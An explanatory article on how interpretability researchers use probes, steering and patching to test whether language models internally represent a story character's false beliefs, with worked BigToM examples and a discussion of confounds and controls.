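# How language models represent the beliefs of other agents internally

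## What researchers look for and the tools they use

A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict the next word. When asked what a mistaken character in a story believes, a model often answers correctly, even though the story also states the truth. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside these networks as they turn text into an answer. In this case, they look for patterns of internal activity that represent the character's belief separately from the facts, and they test whether the answer depends on those patterns.

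Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to oneself and others theory of mind. Their classic test of it is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In the story, Maxi and his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard, and she moves it to a green one while he is out. Children must predict where Maxi will look when he comes home. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because he still believes the chocolate is there. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports the pass rates in the original sample as none of the three- to four-year-olds, 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Many tests of language models follow a later version, the Sally-Anne task, in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box.

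### Why a correct answer is not enough

When a child passes a false-belief test, psychologists usually take it as evidence of theory of mind. The inference is weaker for a language model because the test stories and their answers are all over the internet. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) describe several ways a model could reach the correct answer. It may have memorised the stories or the template they share, it may use a general computation that would work equally well for an outdated photograph, or it may have machinery specifically for beliefs.

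Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that much of the disagreement over whether models "have" theory of mind comes from confusing whether a model gives the same answers as people with whether it computes them the same way. They draw a comparison with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead shows that it recognises itself by touching the dot. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the test, but this would not be evidence of self-recognition.

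Wrong answers are hard to interpret too. In one familiar story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that when the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 often still gave the false-belief answer. That looks like pattern-matching, but in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) found that adding one sentence, stating that the character can see through the material, eliminated most such errors in GPT-4. They took this to mean that the model had trouble inferring what a person can see through a transparent container, but little trouble inferring her beliefs from what she sees.

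Strong models now pass the standard tests but still fail some unusual ones. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026), GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 got full marks on Sally-Anne stories, but no model fully solved two new variations, one with transparent containers and one with the object in plain view on top of the furniture. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment that searched automatically for difficult stories, on which accuracy fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B, both models from 2024. On *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in simulated surroundings, several models were much better at answering questions about beliefs than at completing tasks that depend on them. All these results come from models released before the summer of 2026, and most come from considerably older ones.

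### The BigToM stories

Much of the research on these internal representations takes its stories from BigToM, a dataset that Gandhi and colleagues built in 2023. They wrote a causal template in which a character has a desire, perceives something and forms a belief, and then an event changes the situation. They had GPT-4 fill in the template 200 times and made 25 versions of each result, for a total of 5,000 test items.

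One of the stories is about Noor, a barista. A customer orders a cappuccino with oat milk, and Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker who did not hear the order then swaps it for almond milk. Noor's belief about what is in the pitcher is true in the version where she sees the swap and false in the version where she does not.

To study what a model represents, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) follow each version of the story with a statement about the pitcher and give each pair two labels. The protagonist label records whether Noor believes the statement, and the oracle label records whether it is true in the story.

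| Ending of the story | Statement | Protagonist label | Oracle label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | True | True |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | False | False |
| Noor does not see the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | False | True |
| Noor does not see the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | True | False |

The labels agree in the first two rows and disagree in the last two, so across all four neither predicts the other. The oracle label depends only on the swap and the statement, while the protagonist label also depends on what Noor saw. Zhu and colleagues treat the oracle label as the model's own view, which is an interpretation that needs separate support.

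BigToM has three kinds of question. In *forward belief* questions, the story describes what a character perceived, and the model has to infer what she believes, such as whether Noor thinks the pitcher holds oat milk or almond milk. This means estimating P(belief | percept).

*Forward action* asks what the character will do. Another story has Mei, a pearl diver, spot a promising oyster. An octopus opens it, revealing that there is no pearl inside, and Mei does not notice. Will she dive for the oyster or look for another? The belief is now an unstated step between what she perceived and what she does, so the calculation has to run over the possible beliefs:

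P(action | percept, desire) = Σ over beliefs of P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief | percept)

*Backward belief* means inferring a character's belief from her action. The story says that Mei dived down to collect the oyster but not whether she noticed the octopus, and the question is what she believed. This is the hardest of the three because both her belief and her perception are unknown. People got 82% of these items right when the belief was true and 72% when it was false. Gandhi and colleagues attribute these errors to real ambiguity, because the character might have learned the truth in the meantime.

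The researchers credit a false-belief answer only if the model also gets the matching true-belief story right. Otherwise, a model that overlooked the swap would answer "oat milk" every time and get every false-belief story right for the wrong reason. Under this rule, and with no examples in the prompt, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 97% on forward belief, 79% on forward action and 40% on backward belief.

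Models can also fail in the opposite way, by attributing false beliefs to nearly everyone instead of tracking who saw what. De Haan and colleagues reprint early 2025 results from a different test, ParaphrasedToMi, on which OpenAI's o1-preview answered every false-belief question correctly but only 36% of the true-belief questions.

Some versions of the BigToM stories state the character's first belief ("Noor believes that the milk pitcher contains oat milk"), so a model could copy the false-belief answer from the text. Zhu and colleagues use the versions without that sentence. The stories also have similar syntax, as Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge, so researchers studying a model's internals could mistake its representation of a recurring phrase such as "does not see" for a representation of the belief that the phrase is supposed to produce. BigToM is now valuable for its matched pairs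 of stories. It has little use left as a test of behaviour, because all fourteen model configurations in the same early-2025 results scored between 93.6% and 99.2% on a corrected version.

### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a position. At each position it keeps a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, called the residual stream. At first the vector encodes only the token. Each layer of the model then reads the vector in turn and adds something to it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The highest logit marks the most likely next token.

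Each layer adds the outputs of its feed-forward part and its attention heads. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time, while the attention heads carry information between positions, only from earlier tokens to later ones. Qwen2.5-14B, the main model in Sahin and colleagues' study, has 48 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,920 heads in total.

Because information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, the model's activations at the first mention of oat milk cannot reflect the later swap. At the final token, the whole story is available. Zhu and colleagues record the output of each attention head at that token. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, record the residual stream there instead, which they prefer because it combines the contributions of the attention heads and the feed-forward layers.

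Researchers call these recorded numbers activations. A vector of activations is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has numbers, and a direction in that space can be described by a set of weights, one per dimension. The sum of each activation multiplied by its weight measures how far the point lies along the direction. If the points for "true according to Noor" mostly lie far along some direction and those for "false according to Noor" mostly do not, that direction separates the two cases.

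### Probing, steering and patching

A linear probe is a small classifier that looks for such a direction. The researcher runs the model on many pairs of story and statement, stores an activation vector x for each, and fits weights w and a constant b so that

p = σ(w·x + b)

comes close to 1 when the label is "true" and to 0 when it is "false". Here w·x is the weighted sum just described, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The test is accuracy on stories that played no part in the fitting. High accuracy shows that information sufficient to predict the label is present at that place in the model, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It may be the belief, or it may be something that goes along with the belief in those particular stories. Nor does a probe reveal whether the model makes any use of the information, a gap that Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in their own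 probing results. A low score is inconclusive too, since the information may sit at another position or in a form no weighted sum can read.

Steering changes the activations while the model runs. The researcher picks a direction θ and replaces x with

x + α·σ·θ

where σ is now the normal spread of activations along that direction and α sets the strength of the push. Zhu and colleagues take θ from the weights of a probe. Bortoletto and colleagues take the average difference between activations on two contrasting sets of examples, which requires no probe. If the model used to answer "almond milk" about the Noor who missed the swap, and after the push answers "oat milk", the change had an effect.

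Pushing the model's activations in a direction that simply favours the situation at the start of the story would raise accuracy on false-belief stories but sharply lower it on true-belief ones, so researchers have to report both. They also push in random directions to see whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Even after these checks, a push can change the answer through a mechanism that the undisturbed model never uses.

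Patching replaces some of a model's activations with activations from its processing of another text. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) give an example in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. A model processes "Anna believes the cup is blue" and, when asked what Anna thinks, answers "blue". The researchers then copy one slice of its activations from a second text, where the color is red, into the first run and leave everything else unchanged. The answer changes to "red", so that slice, at that position, carries the color Anna has in mind, or at least enough of it to determine the answer.

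Sahin and colleagues patch one attention head at a time. For each run, they subtract the logit of the original correct answer from the logit of the answer expected after the swap. A head's score is how much this difference grows when they patch that head. A positive score means that the head's output pushed the model towards the expected answer.

The conclusion researchers can draw from a successful swap depends on how the two texts differ. If they patch from a text where Noor sees the milk being swapped into one where she doesn't, three things change together: her belief, the correct answer and the wording about what she saw. A head that merely carried the words "almond milk" to the end of the text would therefore score well. To separate these changes, Sahin and colleagues build some pairs in which the character's belief goes from true to false while the correct answer stays the same, and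 others in which only the answer changes. With pairs like these, researchers can use patching to tie a particular variable to a particular place in the model, which they can't do with a probe or a steering vector alone. When researchers use an optimisation procedure to find the slice they swap, as Steele and colleagues do, the procedure may find one that flips the answer without being part of the model's normal working. Steele and colleagues add several controls against that possibility.

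All three methods need direct access to a model's activations, which companies do not offer for their strongest systems. Steele and colleagues could test GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 only by asking them questions. Both models solved the basic task without error, but the researchers could not examine how. Internal studies therefore use open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. Most of the models studied have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and many are several generations old.

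## Decoding a character's belief with linear probes

If a model represents what Noor believes, a probe should be able to predict the protagonist label from the model's activations, even in stories where that label differs from the oracle label. Zhu and colleagues ran this test on two 7-billion-parameter models, and several later studies reuse their procedure.

### The procedure

The researcher runs the model on a story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and stores the output of every attention head at the last token. The prompt contains no question and no instruction to think about Noor. Mistral-7B-Instruct, the main model in the study, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each pair of story and statement yields 1,024 vectors of 128 numbers, one per head.

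The next step is to fit a separate linear probe for each head, using logistic regression. The formula is again p = σ(w·x + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). For the protagonist label y, which is 1 if Noor believes the statement and 0 if she does not, the fitting procedure chooses w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss over all N training pairs:

L = −(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

The loss is small when the probe gives high probabilities to true labels and low ones to false labels, and it grows quickly as a wrong prediction approaches certainty. The researcher trains a second set of probes in the same way to predict the oracle label, then tests both sets on held-out stories.

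Suppose a head had only three outputs, and fitting the probe had produced w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.4. The model processes the story in which Noor misses the swap, followed by the oat milk statement, and the head's output is x = (0.9, 0.2, 0.6). The weighted sum is 1.8 − 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the probe correctly classifies the statement as true according to Noor. In the version where she sees the swap, the same statement might give x = (0.1, 0.7, 0.4). The sum is then 0.2 − 0.7 + 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.7 and p is about 0.33, so the probe correctly classifies the statement as false according to her.

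Zhu and colleagues also trained a four-way probe that predicts both labels at once. It has one weight vector and one constant for each combination of labels, and it turns the four resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(combination k) = exp(w_k·x + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j·x + b_j)

Suppose the probe's scores are 0.2 for "true for both", 1.5 for "true for Noor, false in the story", −0.6 for "false for Noor, true in the story" and 0.1 for "false for both". The corresponding probabilities are 0.17, 0.61, 0.07 and 0.15, so the probe predicts the second combination. The researchers later used the weight vector for that combination as the steering direction.

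The four-way probe is in one respect an easier test than the binary protagonist probe. Each of its four combinations corresponds to exactly one pairing of two simpler facts: whether Noor saw the swap and whether the statement is true. The four-way probe could therefore score perfectly on a head that encoded only those two facts and nothing about her belief. The binary probe cannot, because its label is "true" both when Noor saw the swap and the statement is true, and when she missed it and the statement is false. A weighted sum of the two facts can get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%.

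### Results on Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B

In Mistral-7B, probes could decode the oracle label from many attention heads across all but the first layers, with the highest accuracy in the middle layers. For the protagonist label, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

That last figure comes from a single split of the data into training and validation sets. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the fitting over 100 random splits, the best protagonist head averaged slightly less.

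| Probe | Layer of best head | All stories | True-belief stories | False-belief stories | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 14 | 97.8% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 50% |
| Protagonist | 10 | 78.3% | 80.7% | 76.2% | 50% |
| Both labels | 12 | 79.0% | 84.0% | 75.3% | 25% |

The probe on the best protagonist head does about equally well on true-belief and false-belief stories. Its scores would be uneven if the head carried only the oracle label (100% on true-belief stories and 0% on false-belief ones) or if the probe got three of the four cases right (100% on one type and 50% on the other).

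The ten best protagonist heads are all in layer 10, with average accuracies between 76.5% and 78.3%. Zhu and colleagues found that all ten beat 75%, after correcting for testing ten heads. However, they had picked those ten as the best of 1,024, and the correction does not account for that selection. The evidence that the heads beat 75% is therefore weaker than the p-values suggest, though they beat guessing by a much larger margin.

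The 25% baseline is easy for the four-way probe to beat, because a head with a perfect oracle signal and no information about the protagonist would already score 50%. None of the ten best heads for the joint task are in layer 10, where the protagonist label alone is easiest to read. One would expect this if the four-way probe could use simpler facts that the binary probe cannot combine.

DeepSeek-7B showed the same lean towards the oracle label. The pattern also held for the other BigToM tasks, where the researchers paired stories with actions or added the character's next action to the story. Heads that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and their probes had similar directions.

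Changing the dataset is a harder test. ToMi, an older benchmark, has short, formulaic stories. In one, Evelyn leaves the cellar and Owen then moves a belt from the bathtub to an envelope. Across Mistral's heads, four-way probe accuracy on ToMi correlated at 0.86 with accuracy on BigToM, so the same heads are informative in both datasets. The probe directions were only moderately similar, however, so the probes do not detect quite the same thing in those heads.

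To see which words these directions respond to, Zhu and colleagues ran the model on a story and projected the activations of the best heads onto the "true for the protagonist, false in the story" direction. They then computed how strongly a small change to each input token would change the projection. The largest values fell on the protagonist's desire and first action, the event that changed the situation, and the phrase about whether she noticed it. A reader would need these parts of the story to work out her belief, but a head that merely registered "does not see" would also depend on them. Control experiments are needed to tell which of the two the heads represent.

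### Early and middle layers

Bortoletto and colleagues fitted one probe per layer to the residual stream of twelve Llama-2 and Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy in decoding the oracle's beliefs rose towards 100% within the first layers. Accuracy for the protagonist's beliefs started low and rose only in the middle layers, to around 80% in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B.

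This order is plausible, since the protagonist label depends on everything the oracle label depends on and also on what the character perceived. Steele and colleagues consider it consistent with their account, in which a model first stores a value such as a color and then selects whose view the question is about. They add that the probes do not separate those two steps.

The early oracle signal may simply come from the wording of the statements. Even the smallest Pythia, with 70 million parameters and six layers, reached 95%, a high score for a model that can barely follow a story. In the sample stories that Zhu and colleagues print, the event usually spoils something: flowers wilt, a cat crushes the tomatoes, a monkey eats the mangoes. The statement that is true at the end therefore tends to contain a word like "wilted" or "crushed", and a probe could predict much of the oracle label from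 such words. This shortcut does not work for the protagonist label, because the same statement is true according to the character in one version of the story and false in the other.

In the earliest layers, protagonist accuracy fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the probe learns accidental features of the training stories that don't carry over to new ones. They allowed each probe up to 1,000 rounds of fitting, but the early-layer probes often overfitted within ten. When they stopped sooner on Llama-2-7B-chat, accuracy returned to chance, so the dip was caused by the fitting and is not evidence about the models. They had the same problem when reproducing the earlier results, and found that Zhu and colleagues' code raises every score below chance to 50%.

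### Changing the prompt

If a model keeps a stable record of what Noor believes, small changes to the prompt should have little effect on the probe's accuracy. Bortoletto and colleagues tested four changes, expecting two to lower accuracy and two to raise it.

| Variation | Change to the prompt | Expected effect | Protagonist accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ten random tokens before the statement | Lower | Generally lower |
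| Misleading | A second statement, taken from another story | Lower | Lower in all models |
| Time specification | A note that the statement refers to the end of the story | Higher | Generally lower |
| Initial belief | A sentence giving the character's first belief | Higher | Higher |

Oracle accuracy stayed at about 95% or above throughout. The researchers conclude that the models' representations of other people's beliefs are brittle, while their representations of the facts are robust.

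Some of the four results support this better than others. Stating the initial belief reveals the false-belief answer, so the gain may not reflect better inference. In the misleading version, the last token follows two statements and the label concerns only one of them, which makes the task harder. The time specification provides the strongest evidence, because accuracy fell even though it removed an ambiguity. Noor did believe it was oat milk at the start of the story, whatever she saw later.

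A change of format can also make a probe fail at some layers while it still works at others. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes truth probes trained on plain statements and then applied to chat-formatted text. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probe still ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time at layer 56, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. If a probe's accuracy drops after a rewording, the model may therefore still represent the information in another direction or at another layer.

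### Heads or the residual stream

Bortoletto and colleagues used Llama-2 and Pythia, and Zhu and colleagues used models from 2023. Researchers have since probed newer models, but often for something other than a character's belief, such as truth, a user's opinion or the model's own answer. In a survey from October 2026, van Duijn and colleagues still rely on Zhu and colleagues' study and its follow-up across model families as evidence that beliefs can be decoded. The newer work is most useful here for what it shows about the choices involved in probing.

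Probing single heads shows where in a layer the information is, and each probe has few weights. But probing every head in Llama-2-70B takes 5,120 probes, compared with 80 for the residual stream. With thousands of probes, the best score will be high partly by luck, so researchers should choose the head using one set of stories and report its accuracy on another.

A residual-stream probe can also pick up information spread over many heads, but it has far more weights to fit. In Llama-2-70B, the residual-stream vector has 8,192 numbers, each with its own weight. BigToM's 200 templates provide at most 800 examples for this task, with two versions of each story and two statements per version. With more weights than examples, a probe can fit almost any set of training labels perfectly, so it needs a penalty on large weights and must be tested on held-out stories.

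In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) compared the two options on a related question, whether a model tracks the truth of statements. They found the results for single heads particularly encouraging. Head-level probes have also worked on models that process video. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that a linear probe could read the protagonist's belief from many heads in LLaVA-Next-Video. *Video-Only ToM* (2026) reports that the heads most sensitive to theory-of-mind tasks are in the middle layers, as in Mistral-7B, and that the signal fades in later layers.

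### Which word position

A probe at the last token has access to the whole story, and it can also detect values that the model retrieves only in response to a question. Steele and colleagues find that a model re-reads a value from the text when a question requires it, instead of holding it in a dedicated store. Prakash et al. (2026) describe a similar retrieval step in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. A probe in the middle of the story could therefore fail to detect the value even if the model later answers correctly.

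The blog post *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) shows how much the probe's position can matter. The experiment used Qwen3-8B and simulated conversations in which a user believed, doubted or was unsure of a claim, such as that the Great Wall is visible from space. At the end of the user's first message, a probe identified the user's attitude with 93.1% accuracy, but a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 86.4%. After several turns on other topics, the probe's accuracy fell to 81.7% and the classifier's to 57.9%. The later position is the better place to look for a belief, even though the probe is less accurate there, because less of its accuracy can come from the user's choice of words.

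The experimenter then prevented the last token from attending to the user's first message and retrained the probes. Accuracy on the user's belief fell to 38–40%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three options, while accuracy on the facts stayed above 80%. In this model, at least, the last token got most of its decodable information about the user's belief by attending to that first message.

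Researchers can also use attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each position. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses them on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, to predict answers to multiple-choice questions. After training on one exam, the probes reached 68% and 51% accuracy on a harder exam with four options per question, without further training. Pooling across positions is useful when researchers don't know in advance where the information will appear. It also gives a probe more chances to detect telling phrases, such as "does not see", at the positions where they occur.

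### Linear or non-linear probes

A weighted sum can miss some information, so Zhu and colleagues also probed Mistral-7B's heads with small neural networks that had one hidden layer of 256 units. Accuracy rose overall, and they concluded that some heads encode belief information non-linearly.

The increase could also come from inference in the probe itself. A probe with a hidden layer can combine "Noor missed the swap" and "the statement is false" to infer that Noor believes the statement, even if the head encodes only those two facts separately. A linear probe cannot combine them this way, so its success is better evidence that the model has already done so.

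The problem becomes more serious when the probe is a language model. In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) ran Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on negotiation and persuasion dialogues, inserted the activations from one layer into a second copy of the model, and asked that copy what the speakers believed, wanted and intended. The copy answered most accurately with activations from early layers. For the persuader's beliefs, Llama-3's accuracy was 60% with activations from layer 0, 20% from layer 15 and 3% from layer 27. Li and colleagues infer that models encode mental states mainly in their early layers. This seems to contradict Bortoletto and colleagues, who found that accuracy for protagonist beliefs rises later in the model.

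The two findings are compatible. Activations from layer 0 contain little more than the words of the dialogue, but the second copy can use its whole network to interpret them. Its success there shows that the dialogue can still be recovered from the activations, but it isn't evidence that the first copy has worked out anyone's beliefs. The low scores for late layers are hard to interpret too, because by then the activations may be in a form that the second copy cannot use. Li and colleagues also found that early layers did best when they used ordinary layer-by-layer probing on Qwen2.5, but negotiators often state what they want, so a probe could pick up much of this from the words. In BigToM's false-belief stories, by contrast, the model has to infer the final belief.

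## Separating belief from what was seen and what is true

A probe can predict what Noor believes without detecting her belief. The stories also contain simpler signals that correlate with her belief, and fitting a probe favours any signal that predicts the label.

### Simpler signals

The most obvious signal is the sentence about what the character noticed. In the Noor story, "sees" marks the true-belief version and "does not see" marks the false-belief version. Wording like this is a perceptual access cue. *MuSeToM* (2026), a benchmark about how characters revise their beliefs, tested two language models, MiniMax-M2.5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, on the cue without the story or the character's initial belief. Both did worse than with the full text, so the cue alone was not enough. A probing study could run a similar check by training a classifier on only the cue sentence.

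Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks..." than after "John looks in the...". A direction fitted only on prompts with "thinks" may therefore partly reflect the verb.

World-state leakage occurs when a measure meant to capture a character's belief picks up the true state of the story's world. Its effect depends on the mix of true-belief and false-belief stories. A probe that detects only the oracle label scores 70% if 70% of the stories are true-belief ones. If all of them are false-belief stories, the belief and oracle labels are always opposites, so a probe can score 100% by reversing the oracle direction.

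Order of mention can also reveal the answer. Oat milk always comes before almond milk in Noor's story, so the false-belief answer is the first value named and the true-belief answer is the last. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) lists similar rules that work on popular benchmarks. For example, many questions in ExploreToM ask which room something is in. Picking the only room the story mentions, or the one it emphasises most, is right 98% of the time, and this rule covers 58% of the dataset.

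If a story names only one value, a model can answer a question about a character's belief by copying that value. Steele and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter model on nested beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks. It scored 94% when the text named one color and 28% when it named two. Guessing between the two colors would have given 50%, but the model tended to answer with the true color rather than the believed one.

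Finally, individual words in the statements may predict the label. *ToMATO* (2025) checks for this in four theory-of-mind benchmarks by counting how often each word appears in correct and incorrect answer options. In BigToM, this is mainly a problem for the oracle label, because of words like "wilted".

### The arithmetic of the labels

In the Noor stories, what Noor saw and what is true together determine what she believes, but a weighted sum of the two correctly predicts her belief in at most three of the four cases. The proof below follows from the design of the stories and is not a published result.

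Let s be +1 if Noor saw the swap and −1 if she missed it. Let o be +1 if the statement is true in the story and −1 if it is false. The protagonist label, coded the same way, is then

p = s × o

It equals the oracle label when she saw the swap and is the opposite when she did not.

| Saw the swap (s) | Statement true in the story (o) | Noor believes it (s × o) | Prediction of the rule "true only if s and o are both +1" |
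|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | True | True |
| +1 | −1 | False | False |
| −1 | +1 | False | False |
| −1 | −1 | True | False (wrong) |

A linear rule adds up αs + βo + c and predicts "true" if the total is positive. To get all four cases right, it would have to satisfy

α + β + c > 0 and −α − β + c > 0

α − β + c < 0 and −α + β + c < 0

Adding the two inequalities in the first line gives 2c > 0, and adding those in the second gives 2c < 0. No value of c satisfies both, so every linear rule gets at least one case wrong. If the four cases are equally common, the best possible accuracy is 75%, which the rule in the table reaches with α = β = 1 and c = −1.

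This makes 75% a more informative baseline than 50%. The best protagonist head in Mistral-7B scores 78.3%, only about three points above that baseline. Pythia-12B scores around 60%, well below it, so its score is not evidence that the model combines the two cues.

A probe with only these two cues can score at most 75%, and it would often score lower. On perfectly balanced data, logistic regression would give both cues a weight of zero and do no better than guessing. A score between 50% and 75% is therefore ambiguous. Accuracy on each of the four cases is more informative, because a rule that reaches 75% using only these cues always fails on one of them. Averaging over many random splits can hide this failure if the failing case changes from split to split.

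The four-way probe has no such ceiling. If each combination of labels has two weights equal to its own values of s and o, the correct combination always scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the others score 0 or −2, so the probe is always right. Its 79.0% accuracy on Mistral-7B is therefore weaker evidence than the binary probe's 78.3%. For "true for Noor, false in the story", both weights are −1, so this direction could just be the sum of "she missed the swap" and "the statement is false".

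### Combinations the model may never use

A binary probe that clearly beats 75% shows that the activations contain more than the two separate cues. It doesn't show that the model worked out a belief. Suppose one unit in the network has the value a = 1 when Noor saw the swap and the statement is true, and a = 0 otherwise. Then

s × o = 4a − s − o − 1

and a linear probe with access to a, s and o can predict the protagonist label perfectly. With thousands of dimensions, a model may well have some unit that responds to two features together, for reasons unrelated to belief.

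Samuel Marks found in 2024 that probes can often read such combinations. In one of his experiments on Llama-2-13B, each statement began with "Alice:" or "Bob:", and some contained "not". A probe could tell whether a statement had exactly one of the two features "Alice:" and "not", although the model had no obvious use for that information. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* gives interference as one possible explanation. The model may compute each feature slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe can pick up the difference.

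The effect doesn't appear in every model. One commenter tried a similar experiment on another model and got above 90% accuracy on the simple features but no more than 75% on the combination. The combination may also be weakly represented. In the small artificial network in *Compressed Computation* (2025), reading it took weights of up to about 13, compared with 4 for a simple feature. A penalty on large weights therefore makes a probe less likely to rely on such a by-product.

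In these stories, a belief is the combination of what was seen and what is true, so a model that tracks Noor's belief has to compute that combination. Decoding it therefore can't show on its own whether the model represents her belief. Researchers also need to change the activations and see whether the model's answers change. And they need stories in which the character learns the truth in some other way, such as from a phone call or a label on the carton. A representation of her belief should carry over to those stories, while a by-product of the word "sees" probably would not.

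### Shuffled labels and principal components

Bortoletto and colleagues ran two controls on their protagonist probes. In the first, they randomly shuffled the labels, so that whether a story-statement pair counted as "true according to Noor" no longer depended on the text. Probes trained on these labels performed at chance. The Llama-2 probes did much better on the real labels, but the researchers considered Pythia's accuracy too low to show such a difference.

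They adapted the idea from Hewitt and Liang, who introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, gives the resulting measure as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang's version is more demanding. They gave every word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A powerful probe could memorise those labels and apply them to new sentences, which would reveal that its score came from the probe itself. Labels shuffled separately for each example leave nothing to reuse, so even a very powerful probe should score at chance on held-out stories. Bortoletto and colleagues' result therefore rules out memorisation and leaks between training and test data as explanations for the high scores, but not a correlated cue such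 as the words "does not see", because shuffling breaks the label's link to those words as thoroughly as its link to the belief.

An experiment by Steele and colleagues shows that this control settles little. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe on the color word identified with 100% accuracy whether the word came from a clause about belief or one about reality, while probes with shuffled labels scored near chance. Yet the part of the activations that carried the color into the answer was not the part that selected whose view to report.

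In their second control, Bortoletto and colleagues reduced the number of weights in the probe by projecting the activations onto their first 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. For the Llama-2 models, the probes generally kept most of their accuracy with far fewer dimensions than the original vector. The researchers conclude that the belief representations lie in a low-dimensional subspace. This result makes it less likely that the probes depend on obscure details spread over thousands of dimensions, but a cue as prominent as "does not see" could also lie along one of the main directions.

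A stricter control shuffles labels only among examples that share the suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this control to probes that predict success from a model's hidden states. Success rates differ between positions in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by inferring the position. Shuffling labels within each position preserves that position's success rate. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

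A belief study could likewise shuffle labels separately within the "sees" and "does not see" stories, but it could not hold both cues fixed. Among stories where Noor missed the swap and the statement is false, every protagonist label is "true", so shuffling changes nothing. The two cues together determine the belief in this design, so only different stories can separate belief from the combination of cues.

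### What the oracle label measures

Zhu and colleagues interpret the oracle probe as detecting the model's own belief, while Bortoletto and colleagues describe the label as the perspective of an omniscient observer. These descriptions are not equivalent. Noor's milk pitcher is fictional, so there is no fact about it outside the story for the model to believe.

Truth directions separate true statements from false ones in a model's activations. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) studied them in Llama-2 and OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Some prompts described a picture that the model was not shown, such as one of four children playing in water, and then stated that the children were wet. Calling the description incorrect should change how a model represents the second statement if the model treats whatever the text asserts as true,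 but not if it relies on its own estimate of whether the description is true.

The probes generally responded to relevant context, but also to unrelated sentences. Schouten and colleagues left specific people out of their texts because a truth probe might otherwise detect what a person in the text believes. This problem is hard to avoid with BigToM stories, which are about such people.

A truth direction can also depend on the role a model is playing. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a "factuality" direction in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, using questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. When a user announced that it was "opposite day", false answers moved to the factual side. The researchers then added opposite-day examples to the training data and got a direction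 that did not flip with the instruction. This new direction still flipped for questions about chakras after a conversation that portrayed the model as a god, while general science questions stayed roughly where they were. When two models argued over whether they were conscious, the direction swung back and forth as the speaker changed.

An explicit story, a science-fiction tale about a civilisation inside the sun, had much less effect and hardly changed the model's representations of related questions. An oracle probe, by contrast, only works if it tracks the events of a story. These results do not conflict, because the prompts and word positions differ, but they are a reason not to assume that oracle probes and truth probes measure the same thing.

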